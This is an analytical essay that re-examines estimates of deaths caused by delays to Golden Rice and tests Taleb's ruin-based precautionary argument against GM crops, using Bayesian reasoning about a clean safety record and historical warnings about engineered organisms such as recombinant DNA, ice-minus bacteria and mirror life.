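Critics most often cite an estimate by Wesseler and Zilberman, who applied their real-options model to India in 2014. They used earlier work by Alexander Stein and colleagues, who found that India lost about 2.3 million years of healthy life a year to vitamin A deficiency, including those lost in 71,600 child deaths. In Stein's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 life-years a year, or 9 per cent of the total. Starting in 2012 instead of 2002 would therefore have lost India 2.04 million life-years. Discounting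 later years at 3 per cent reduces this to 1.425 million, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 1.4 million.

This figure counts life-years, though people often repeat it as 1.4 million lives. A small child who dies loses decades of healthy life, so the number of deaths is much smaller. If the rice prevented 9 per cent of deaths as well as 9 per cent of lost life-years, it would save about 6,400 children a year, or 64,000 over the decade. Some of the losses also lie in the future, because Wesseler and Zilberman compare two programmes that run forever and differ only in their starting date, and farmers would have needed years to adopt the rice after 2002.

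The main weakness of the estimate is its starting date of 2002. The only Golden Rice then was the first version, which had 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the improved rice was three years away. In their 2016 reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman defend the date by saying that experienced breeders and genetic engineers had expected the rice to be ready by then, and that regulation delayed it. But scientists often underestimate how long their work will take, and regulation does not explain why the early plants made so little beta-carotene.

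Their other well-known figure is US$199 million a year, which they describe as a measure of the opposition's economic power. It is the answer to the question of how large a cost India's government must have feared from Golden Rice to make waiting rational. They calculate it in three steps:

1. The rice would bring India net benefits worth about $2.76 billion, valuing a year of healthy life at $500.
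2. A government that expects to wait ten years for an answer, and thinks it equally likely that its fears are true or false, should wait if the feared cost exceeds

   G\* = V × [μ + (1 − q)h] / (μ + h)

   where V is the net benefit, μ the discount rate (2.955 per cent), q the probability that the fears are false (0.5) and h the yearly chance of an answer (0.1). The fraction comes to 0.614, so G\* is about $1.7 billion.
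3. Spread over ten years, this is $199 million a year.

Wesseler and Zilberman infer this sum from the delay, so it can't also be evidence of what caused the delay. No Indian official stated it, and nobody paid it. If the reason India didn't plant Golden Rice was that breeders had none ready, the government may have feared nothing, and the true sum could be zero. The estimated loss from the ten-year wait is a separate number, $707 million in total.

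In their reply they conclude that misguided regulation led to the loss of "millions of healthy life-years and billions of dollars". Their pessimistic scenario, the one they chose to publish in detail, gives a smaller discounted loss of 1.4 million life-years, worth $0.7 billion. They also calculated an optimistic scenario with much larger benefits, so the claim has some basis, but it assumes that the rice would have done far better than in the pessimistic scenario.

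### Counts of dead children

Some other writers count deaths directly. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, writes in Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity* that about eight million children died of vitamin A deficiency during twelve years of delay, and asks whether opponents of GM crops are "partly responsible". His figure covers every death from the deficiency worldwide, including those in parts of Africa where people eat mostly maize or cassava. Golden Rice could have prevented only a small fraction of the eight million deaths.

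His total also implies about 670,000 deaths a year from vitamin A deficiency, in line with a 2008 estimate in *The Lancet* that researchers have since revised sharply downwards. In 2015 Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated that the deficiency had killed 105,700 children in 2013. The estimate fell partly because fewer children are now deficient and partly because researchers reassessed how many deaths the deficiency causes.

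The newest estimate is by Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* quotes her conclusion that delay "has killed about 106,000 children" and blinded another 210,000 to 425,000, in 11 countries where people eat a lot of rice. Reason calls the estimate conservative, but its article doesn't give the starting year, the number of people who would have eaten the rice or how well it would have worked.

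Olvera may have scaled down figures from the World Health Organization (WHO), which says that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency each year and that half of them die within a year. Her upper figure for blindness is also twice her lower one, and her figure for deaths is half of the lower one. If she did use the WHO's numbers, she left out children who die of infections without first going blind, which would make her death toll too low. But the WHO's range dates from the early 1990s, when the deficiency was far more common, and using it for recent years would make the toll too high. She may also have counted some of the dead twice by adding "another" 210,000 blind children.

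Olvera's total averages about 4,400 deaths a year across 11 countries over the 24 years since 2002. This is fewer than the 6,400 a year that Wesseler and Zilberman's pessimistic scenario implies for India alone, so her estimate is cautious by the standards of the older literature. Its main problem, which theirs shares, is that opponents can be blamed for all of these deaths only if the rice could have been ready near the start of the period.

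### Would the rice have worked?

Only two feeding trials have tested how well people absorb beta-carotene from Golden Rice. Guangwen Tang and colleagues gave the rice to five healthy American adults and reported in 2009 that 3.8 micrograms of its beta-carotene produced one microgram of vitamin A, much better than the standard ratio of 12 to 1. In 2012 they published a trial with 68 schoolchildren in Hunan, China, who ate Golden Rice or spinach or took beta-carotene in oil. The ratio for the rice was 2.3 to 1, nearly as good as for the oil.

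The journal retracted the Chinese study in 2015 for ethical failings. Tang's team could not show that a local ethics committee had approved the trial or that all the families had given proper consent, and parents had not been told clearly that the rice was genetically modified. Nobody showed that the measurements were false. Wesseler and Zilberman cited the study in 2014, but they based their estimate of the benefits on Stein's earlier work, so the retraction doesn't change their totals.

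Even if both trials are taken at face value, they don't show how well Golden Rice works in children who are short of vitamin A. According to an essay published by Food Revolution Network, all the participants were well nourished, and the Chinese children ate balanced meals in which fat supplied 20 per cent of the energy. The body needs fat to absorb beta-carotene, and the poorest children eat less fat. But people who are short of vitamin A tend to convert beta-carotene more efficiently. Only a trial in deficient children could show which effect is stronger, and nobody has published one. In Zambia, Amanda Palmer and colleagues gave children maize conventionally bred to contain more beta-carotene. The children's blood contained more beta-carotene afterwards but no more vitamin A, perhaps because few of them were very deficient to begin with.

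GR2E also typically has only a few micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, much less than the best plants of 2005, and some of it breaks down in storage. Opponents told Philippine officials that farmers would have to vacuum-pack the rice to preserve it. Supporters now claim only that the rice could supply up to half of a young child's daily vitamin A requirement. That could still help a child whose diet provides the rest.

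Meanwhile, other programmes have reduced vitamin A deficiency. Many governments give young children a high-dose vitamin A capsule twice a year, which costs roughly a dollar or two per child including delivery. A Philippine law of 2000 requires companies to add vitamin A to cooking oil, sugar and wheat flour, and Bangladesh requires it in cooking oil. In Philippine surveys, the share of preschool children with the deficiency fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008, then rose to 20 per cent in 2013. In India it fell from about 60 per cent in the early 2000s to about 18 per cent in 2016 to 2018, though the surveys used different methods.

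Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the alternatives have existed for years without solving the problem, especially in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that Golden Rice would be cheaper. Stein's group put its cost at $3 to $19 per year of healthy life saved. Capsules have to reach each child every six months, and families who live far from shops buy little fortified food, whereas farmers could save and replant Golden Rice seed. This is a good argument for adding the rice to existing programmes. But children who already get capsules have less to gain from it, so estimates based on deficiency levels from twenty years ago overstate its benefit today.

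Scientists also disagree about how many deaths vitamin A prevents. Early trials found that capsules cut child mortality by about 23 per cent. DEVTA, a later trial among a million Indian children, found a reduction of only 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Critics doubt that as many children received the capsules as DEVTA's organisers reported. If the trial's result is roughly right, though, the deficiency kills far fewer Indian children than Stein's group assumed, and Golden Rice would have saved correspondingly fewer.

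Finally, people would have to eat the rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults, whose willingness to eat Golden Rice depended mostly on reliable information and on whether they expected to find it in shops. Survey answers are weak evidence of what poor families would buy. Bohol, Mindoro, Benguet and Negros Occidental restrict GM crops locally, which would also have limited planting.

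Zinc rice is a better guide to uptake, because it comes from the same institute and faces no legal obstacle. The Philippines released its first variety in 2016, and PhilRice hopes to reach around 35,000 households by 2028, just over 0.1 per cent of Filipino households. Golden Rice was never likely to make up a tenth of the national harvest by 2027, even with more publicity and a bigger promotion budget.

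### A defensible range

Given these uncertainties, the death toll from the delay can only be estimated as a rough range. Stevens and colleagues attributed 1.7 per cent of deaths among young children in poorer countries in 2013 to vitamin A deficiency. The table applies that share to each country's child deaths. For India, it also shows the older, higher toll that Wesseler and Zilberman used. The estimates for the two longer delays assume that Golden Rice prevents 9 per cent of the deaths from deficiency, as in Stein's pessimistic scenario, and that GM rules and opposition caused five to twelve years of delay.

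| Delay | Deaths the rice might have prevented each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, since the April 2024 ruling | 0 to 250 | 0 to about 600 |
| Philippines and Bangladesh, five to twelve years | About 260 | 1,300 to 3,100 |
| India, five to twelve years | 2,000 to 6,400 | 10,000 to 77,000 |

The Philippine row is based on about 1,000 deaths a year from vitamin A deficiency. The upper estimate assumes that the rice would have reached half of the children at risk and prevented half of the deaths among those it reached, which is optimistic for a crop still in its pilot stage. If uptake were as slow as it was for zinc rice, the estimate would be close to zero.

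The Indian row makes up most of any total, but it is also the most speculative. Developers had GR2E varieties ready for the Philippines and Bangladesh, but India was much further from approving one. To blame opponents for the Indian deaths, we have to assume that without their opposition India would have bred, approved and distributed the rice soon after it became available elsewhere. Wesseler and Zilberman think domestic opposition is the reason it didn't, and India's rejection of Bt eggplant gives their view some support.

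A reasonable estimate is therefore that the delay caused deaths in the low thousands in the countries that came close to planting Golden Rice. The total could be in the tens of thousands if India would have followed. Claims of millions of deaths have no good support. The number could be close to zero if the rice does little for deficient children, which a feeding trial could test. Most of these deaths, if they occurred, resulted from slow approval under ordinary GM rules. Only those in the Philippines since April 2024 resulted directly from a court's precautionary ruling, and their number will grow for as long as the order stays in force.

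## What can three decades without catastrophe show about ruin reasoning?

Farmers grew GM crops on a large scale for thirty seasons, from 1996 to 2025, and none of the harms that followed came close to ruin. Critics often treat this as refuting the ruin argument, while Taleb and colleagues give it almost no weight. The strength of this evidence depends on how large a yearly risk people feared and on whether smaller disasters would be expected before a ruinous one.

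### How little a clean record rules out

Suppose GM crops carry the same unknown risk p of causing ruin every year. The chance of getting through 30 years is then (1 − p)³⁰. By a common convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would have given the observed record less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is the value at which (1 − p)³⁰ equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty years without catastrophe rule out only yearly risks of ruin above about 9.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is very weak, because it still allows a yearly risk of 9 per cent, which would make ruin 99 per cent likely within 50 years. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 per cent takes about 300 safe years. Ruling out a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, the example Taleb and colleagues use, takes about 30,000, more than twice as long as people have farmed.

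The record is shorter still if the risk depends on how much land the crops cover. The 3.75 billion hectares that ISAAA counts between 1996 and 2024 equal only about 17 years of planting at the 2024 area, which raises the limit to 16 per cent a year. If harm grows faster than area, as Taleb and colleagues expect, the small early plantings count for even less. Thirty years of safety are also no evidence against a danger that takes forty years to appear.

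### Why smaller harms matter more

The limit ignores whatever else people knew about the crops. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, takes it into account. Imagine someone in 1996 who saw a 10 per cent chance that GM crops carried a 1 per cent yearly risk of ruin, and a 90 per cent chance that they carried none. If the crops were dangerous, the world still had a 74 per cent chance of surviving 30 years (0.99³⁰). If they were harmless, it was certain to survive. The probability that they are dangerous is now

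(0.1 × 0.74) / (0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.076

Three decades without catastrophe should lower this person's estimate from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent. The change is small because even dangerous crops would probably not have caused a catastrophe in that time. If the feared risk had been one in ten thousand a year, the estimate would have fallen only to 9.97 per cent.

The result changes if we would expect precursor events, which are smaller harms that come before ruin or happen more often than it. Suppose the dangerous crops would also have caused smaller disasters, so that the yearly chance of a visible disaster, including ruin, was 10 per cent. The chance of 30 years without one is then 4.2 per cent (0.9³⁰), and the estimate falls to 0.5 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

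| Yearly chance of ruin or a visible precursor, if the crops are dangerous | Probability that they are dangerous after 30 years with neither |
|---|---|
| 1% (ruin only) | 7.6% |
| 3% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.01% |

How much three decades without catastrophe can show about the risk of ruin depends on how closely that risk is tied to the risk of smaller disasters. The ruin argument's own mathematics offers one estimate. Taleb and colleagues name power laws as the typical fat-tailed distributions. Under a power law, the chance of a harm at least as large as x is proportional to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. One of their graphs uses α = 1 as an extremely fat-tailed case. With that value, disasters at least a tenth as large as ruin are ten times as frequent as ruin. A 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone would then come with a 10 per cent yearly risk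 of killing at least 800 million people (the 10 per cent row of the table).

The same reasoning applies to much smaller risks of ruin. If the risk is one in ten thousand a year and α is 1, the yearly chance of a disaster that kills at least eight million people is 10 per cent. No GM crop has caused a disaster on that scale in 30 years. So if the harms follow a power law, the record is evidence against even risks that are too small to test by counting safe years.

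Taleb and colleagues could answer that ruin might come without warning. They write that the past may contain nothing that predicts a fatal event, as with the crash of 2008. A gene that did no damage until it reached some critical species would leave a clean record until then. But in that case smaller harms would not follow the same distribution as ruin, and anyone who fears such a threshold would have to give a reason to expect one.

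An event counts as a precursor only if it is more likely when the danger is real. The escapes of bentgrass and canola that researchers found do not qualify on their own, because botanists would expect harmless GM plants to escape too. A gene that moved through one species after another and did serious damage in each would qualify, but nobody has reported one.

Taleb and colleagues' comparison with Russian roulette is right if we know the gun is loaded, but the dispute over GM crops is about whether there is a bullet at all. Surviving repeated pulls of the trigger is evidence that the gun is empty, and the evidence is stronger when the gun has fewer chambers. If a player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a six-chamber revolver holds one bullet, and he survives 30 pulls, spinning the cylinder before each, the probability that it is loaded falls to about one in 2,000. If the gun had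 10,000 chambers, the same 30 pulls would leave the probability at almost 10 per cent.

### Can survivors trust their own survival?

People can only look back on histories that left survivors, so some philosophers think survival deserves less weight than these calculations give it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic shadow* (2010) that people who estimate the risk of asteroids or supervolcanoes from past frequencies will systematically underestimate it. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody survived to observe.

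Their example is an eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in each period and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. In any one period there is a 50 per cent chance of no eruption, a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 45 per cent chance of extinction. Survivors see only the first two outcomes, so they find an eruption in about one period out of eleven (5 divided by 55). The true rate is 5.5 times as high.

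Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation starts from a known rate, whereas real people have to infer it from the record. If eruptions were that frequent and that deadly, humanity would almost certainly be extinct, so long survival is evidence that they are rare. He finds that the two effects cancel out and that the observed frequency is a fair guide.

The algebra is short. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, all of which people survived, is

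(pq)^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = q^k × p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

The factor q^k doesn't contain p, so the deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect how we compare possible values of p. The best estimate of p is k/n, as it would be for a coin. With two eruptions in 22 periods, the history is about 5,000 times more probable if the true rate is one in eleven than if it is one in two.

Thomas also imagines a Martian watching Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out but didn't, so she can clearly treat our survival as evidence. Thomas sees no reason why people on Earth, who know the same facts, should draw a different conclusion. He admits that his argument relies on a contested view about what people may infer from their own existence. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* had already defended the simple estimate from past frequencies, though its author thought there was a high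 chance of having missed something.

The dispute hardly affects the verdict on GM crops. On Thomas's view, 30 safe years lower the estimate in the earlier example from 10 to 7.6 per cent, while someone who gives survival no weight would stay at 10 per cent. But both can count the absence of precursors as evidence, because they would have been alive to notice them. Given that no ruin occurred, the chance of a precursor in that example was about 9 per cent a year, so 30 years without one lower the sceptic's estimate to 0.6 per cent, close to the 0.5 per cent from the full calculation. In a discussion of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, another forum post, one commenter similarly argues that the scarcity of known near misses from asteroids and supervolcanoes weakens the worry about the shadow. The commenter still thinks that past survival is poor evidence about new kinds of danger.

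Taleb and colleagues' own argument depends on Thomas being right that survivors can learn from having survived. They write that if nature did not keep its shocks mostly local, "we would not be here today", and they trust nature because its long track record has great statistical power. If that record counts as evidence, so does the record of GM crops, although it carries only a little weight because it covers 30 years instead of billions. Taleb and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that evidence of no harm needs "a very long history" to carry any weight.

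### When is a false alarm worth its cost?

Even if every fear about GM crops was mistaken, it wouldn't follow that acting on such fears is bad policy. Suppose a precaution costs F whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of M if it is. With probability p that the danger is real, acting pays when

p × M > F, or p > F / M

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile whenever the danger is more likely than one in 1,000. Suppose a government acts on 500 separate warnings, each with a one in 500 chance of being right. It should expect 499 false alarms and one justified precaution. If each precaution does one unit of harm, all 500 do 500 units and prevent 1,000. Critics could list hundreds of mistakes, even though the policy prevented twice as much harm as it caused.

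The American swine flu programme of 1976 illustrates this. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) gives the figures. A new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December because of reports of a rare nerve disease among the some 40 million people who had been vaccinated.

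Including lawsuits, the programme cost about $225 million. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion. Counting only money and ignoring inflation, vaccinating everyone was worthwhile if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 3 per cent, or above 6 per cent if the vaccine would have prevented only half the loss. Every new flu strain that scientists then knew of had been followed by a major epidemic, so they had reason to put the chance much higher. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the decision was not obviously wrong even in hindsight. But the government could have handled it better. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which might have spared people the side effects, though others feared that the vaccine would then arrive too late.

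False alarms can still count against the people who raise them, because they are evidence that those people's probabilities were too high. If 100 independent warnings each have a 1 per cent chance of being right, there is a 37 per cent chance that all of them prove false. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that all prove false is about 1 in 38,000. A long list of false alarms can therefore discredit someone who claims that disaster is likely, but not someone who claims only that it is possible and would be very bad.

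A ban that removes only a small part of a danger needs a much higher chance of ruin to justify it than a ban that removes all of it. Suppose ruin means eight billion deaths, and blocking Golden Rice led to about 80,000, roughly the top of the range that includes India. Ruin would then be 100,000 times as bad as the false alarm, and a one in 100,000 chance of it would be enough to justify the ban if blocking Golden Rice removed the whole danger. But farmers elsewhere still plant more than 200 million hectares of other GM crops. If the ban removed a thousandth of the danger, it would be justified only if the total chance of ruin from GM crops was above 1 per cent.

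### Can any record count against the rule?

Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, which reduces the threshold F/M to zero. The society should then act on any warning with a probability above zero, and no number of false alarms could show that it had acted too often.

This isn't a logical error, because the rule is about what to do rather than a prediction, and people can defend it by appealing to what they value. A fire drill isn't refuted because the building didn't burn down. But unlike supporters of an ordinary safety rule, supporters of a rule with infinite stakes can't say what record would persuade them to relax it. They also can't claim the support of experience, since every possible experience fits the rule equally well.

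Taleb and colleagues openly accept part of this. They say their method "relies on probability theory without computing probabilities". On their project page, they advertise a reply to critics that explains "the death of Popperian science". The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation, which would refute it if made. They also deny that their principle has anything to do with Pascal's wager, the best-known argument from infinite stakes.

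Their treatment of doubt makes the rule even harder to challenge. They argue that the less we trust a scientific model, the more cautious we should be, because uncertainty widens the range of possible outcomes and makes the worst ones more likely. This argument has some merit when a society relies on a model alone to avoid disaster. But it also means that a badly designed study can strengthen the case for a ban both because its result suggests harm and because the dispute over it adds to the doubt.

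The rule that people should avoid ruin at all costs applies only if someone first shows that a risk could spread through the whole system. The paper says that scientists can determine this by studying how the system's parts are connected. Thirty years of field data help test whether GM crops pose such a risk, because they show how far genes travel, which species they enter and what happens there. The data can therefore weaken the claim that the rule applies to GM crops, although they can't refute the rule itself.

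### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to determine whether precaution usually proves unnecessary. In *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*, they examined 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators acted against a danger that did not exist. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the suspected danger was not real. Hansen and Tickner listed all the cases in a later chapter for the European Environment Agency.

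| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | GM organisms |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. Saccharin, a sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that scientists now generally think doesn't occur in people. Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects, and American regulators held back approvals for years despite evidence that irradiated food was safe. After the blight of 1970, the US Department of Agriculture expected a second disaster and had farmers plant extra maize in 1971, but the disease did far less damage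 when it returned.

In one of the four cases the government ran a mass vaccination, and in another it expanded the maize crop. Taleb and colleagues themselves distrust precautions like these, which add something instead of banning something. None of the four was a ban on a technology that people feared might destroy the world, so the review contains no confirmed false alarm about ruin.

Hansen and Tickner classed GM organisms as an unsettled case, and did the same with the claim that Bt maize harms monarch butterflies. They reached that verdict before the National Academies' 2016 review and the larger rat studies. A reviewer today could reasonably say that scientists are highly confident GM food has not caused widespread illness, and call that fear a false alarm. But "GM crops" is too broad a heading for a single verdict, because the fear that inserted genes would escape has come true and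 belongs elsewhere in the table.

Some of the classifications are hard to accept. The list puts BSE and its human form among the unsettled cases, although by 2013 scientists broadly agreed that people had caught the disease from cattle. It lists monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally regard as safe, as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Reclassifying one case wouldn't affect their main finding, that many alleged false alarms were not false.

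The chapter's broader conclusion, that false alarms are "few and far between", is weaker because it depends on how strictly a false alarm is defined. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. For example, the chapter reports that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If a false alarm requires such proof, most mistaken alarms will be counted as unsettled. Among the cases with a clear answer, four out of 32 were false alarms, or one in eight. If all the unsettled cases also proved harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, more than half.

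The list is also a poor sample. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation, who chose famous disputes. It omits warnings that people quickly forgot and most precautions that nobody complained about, whether or not they were needed. Some warnings also look like false alarms because the precautions worked. The list includes ozone depletion, for example, where governments acted before the worst of the damage.

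Supporters of precaution select their cases too. The agency's first volume of case studies contained only cases of too little precaution. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The Nature Institute quotes another passage from the second volume, which urges stricter rules for GM crops to avoid "a late lessons case in the making". We can't learn from either side's collection how often warnings come true. To find out, somebody would have to record every serious warning when it was first made, with a probability attached, and check the results decades later.

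### The pause of 1974

The closest comparisons for GM crops are earlier and later warnings about engineered bacteria. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and to copy it in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*. Colleagues pointed out that *E. coli* lives in people. An engineered strain might infect a laboratory worker, spread from person to person and cause cancer, or pass antibiotic resistance to other bacteria.

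Berg held back, and in July 1974 he and ten other prominent biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The rules called for more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier, and for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

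Scientists then tested the fears one at a time. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it survived in their guts for only a few days. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to such work. James Watson, one of the eleven who signed the letter, later regretted signing it.

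The biochemist Erwin Chargaff was not satisfied with rules like these. He objected in 1976 that people can stop splitting the atom but cannot recall a new form of life. Taleb and colleagues make the same argument about crops. Chargaff was right that a bacterium that thrived in the wild could not be recalled, but the laboratory strain didn't thrive there, and a few cheap experiments were enough to show this.

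The pause was probably a false alarm, but it delayed little research. The complete halt lasted seven months and covered a small part of biology. The pause also had a clear way to end, because the people who called for it said which experiments worried them and then helped to measure the danger.

### Frost, rain and dying wheat

Some strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* make a protein on which ice crystals form, so plants that carry these bacteria freeze at slightly higher temperatures. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for the protein. They hoped farmers could spray the altered bacteria on crops to crowd out the ordinary kind and prevent damage from light frosts.

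Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who campaigned against genetic engineering, led the opposition. Opponents feared that the new bacteria would replace the ordinary, ice-forming bacteria far beyond the fields. The ice-forming bacteria also drift into clouds, where they may help rain form, so their disappearance might change the climate. A few ecologists thought the effect on rain deserved study. Rifkin's group sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the first field test because the government had not properly assessed its environmental effects.

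The tests went ahead on strawberries and potatoes in California in April 1987, after vandals had pulled up some of the plants. The bacteria reduced frost damage, and monitors found very few of them beyond the plots. A trial on a small field couldn't show what would happen to rainfall if farmers sprayed the bacteria across a continent. Bacteria without the ice gene already occur in nature and had not driven out the others, which was a better reason for confidence. The product never reached the market.

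A much more extreme claim followed in New Zealand, where a Royal Commission was deciding what the country should do about genetic modification. In 2001 Elaine Ingham, a soil biologist at Oregon State University, gave evidence for the Green Party about *Klebsiella planticola*, a common soil bacterium. Researchers had engineered a strain to turn crop waste into alcohol. Michael Holmes, a student who worked with Ingham, added it to small containers of sandy soil, and the wheat in them died. Ingham told the commission that the strain, if released, could have spread through the world's soils and killed all land plants.

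She extrapolated from a laboratory experiment with wheat to every plant on Earth. Other scientists calculated that the bacteria made far too little alcohol to poison plants in ordinary soil, and they found no evidence that the strain could outcompete the bacteria already living there. They also could not find the published study as she had cited it, or any sign that American regulators had been about to approve a release. Ingham and the Green Party withdrew the claim and apologised to the commission. Critics disproved this warning within weeks, without releasing the bacteria or waiting for decades of safe use.

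### Mirror bacteria

The newest warning about engineered organisms, which concerns mirror bacteria, is still unresolved. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Nearly all organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the enzymes and immune systems of ordinary organisms often fail to recognise mirror molecules. Such a bacterium might therefore cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it.

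Thirty-eight scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to the development of mirror life on 12 December 2024, as HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* reports. They published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal of their field. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that the bacteria would be safe. Like Taleb and colleagues, they put the burden of proof on those who claim safety.

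No one has tested the complete claim, because no mirror organism exists and making one would create the danger. The argument is based on experiments with mirror molecules and on established biology, and there are reasons to doubt part of it. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could digest fewer of the nutrients around it. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), an article from the Russian-language outlet KZ24 News, reports that British scientific advisers have noted that the bacterium's shape could hinder some of the ways in which bacteria infect cells, although it could also help it avoid immune defences. The article also calls it an exaggeration to say that the bacteria would certainly destroy all life.

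In 2024 the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and KZ24 News gives the World Health Organization's current estimate as about the same. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes the whole field as being in its infancy. But several bodies took up the warning in 2026:

- The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that self-replicating mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread past natural barriers with catastrophic results.
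- In July the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a strategy to ensure that nobody anywhere creates mirror life.
- On 28 September scientists and regulators met at the National University of Singapore to discuss it.

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title's judgement, but finds that preventing mirror life is harder than one might expect. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that among scientists who expect the technology to arrive, some want to ban such research and others would accept heavy restrictions. Most proposals would forbid only the creation of a mirror cell that can reproduce, and would still allow scientists to make individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs.

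The precaution has done little harm so far, because nobody sells a mirror organism, no farmer or patient depends on one, and the most useful applications don't need one. If the warning is a false alarm, society loses some basic research and perhaps a few industrial uses. That is a far smaller loss than Europe or the Philippines suffered by restricting GM crops.

### What separated the better warnings

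Most of the differences between these warnings were visible before anyone knew the outcome. The table compares them with the warning about GM crops.

| Warning | Could scientists check the steps without risking the disaster? | Who endorsed it | Cost of heeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, and they did so within about five years | Leading scientists in the field, against their own interests | Seven months' pause, then safety rules |
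| Frost-preventing bacteria | The spread, yes; the effect on rain, only indirectly | A campaign group and a few ecologists | About four years' delay for one product |
| *Klebsiella* | Yes, and key steps failed | One soil biologist and a political party | Almost nothing |
| Mirror bacteria | Only some of them | 38 scientists, including several who had wanted to make them | Little so far |
| GM crops | Spread and safety to eat, largely; a slow effect at full scale, no | Taleb and colleagues, campaigners and few crop scientists | Lost harvests, and possibly thousands of lives |

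An endorsement of precaution carries more weight when the people giving it lose something by it. Berg gave up an experiment, and some members of the mirror-life group gave up a scientific ambition. Campaigners against genetic engineering had nothing comparable to give up, though that doesn't show they were wrong. Specialists can also benefit from warning of danger, because alarming research attracts attention and money.

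A detailed mechanism is probably the more reliable sign. The *Klebsiella* claim was refuted because it was specific enough for others to calculate how much alcohol the bacteria made. The mirror-life report lists steps that biologists can examine separately, such as whether immune cells detect mirror proteins. Taleb and colleagues never explained how a particular gene in a GM crop would cause the biosphere to collapse. They regard that as a strength, because they think the worst dangers are the ones nobody has thought of, but it also left their critics with no specific prediction to check.

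Good reasoning does not guarantee a correct warning. The scientists of 1974 named a mechanism, acted against their own interests and asked for little, and the danger still didn't appear. If we count GM crops alongside recombinant DNA, the frost bacteria and *Klebsiella*, four warnings about engineered organisms have failed. That is far too few to show that such warnings are always false, or to justify ignoring the next one. With four failures, the method used for the 30 safe years gives an upper limit of 53 per cent on the share of such warnings that are true.

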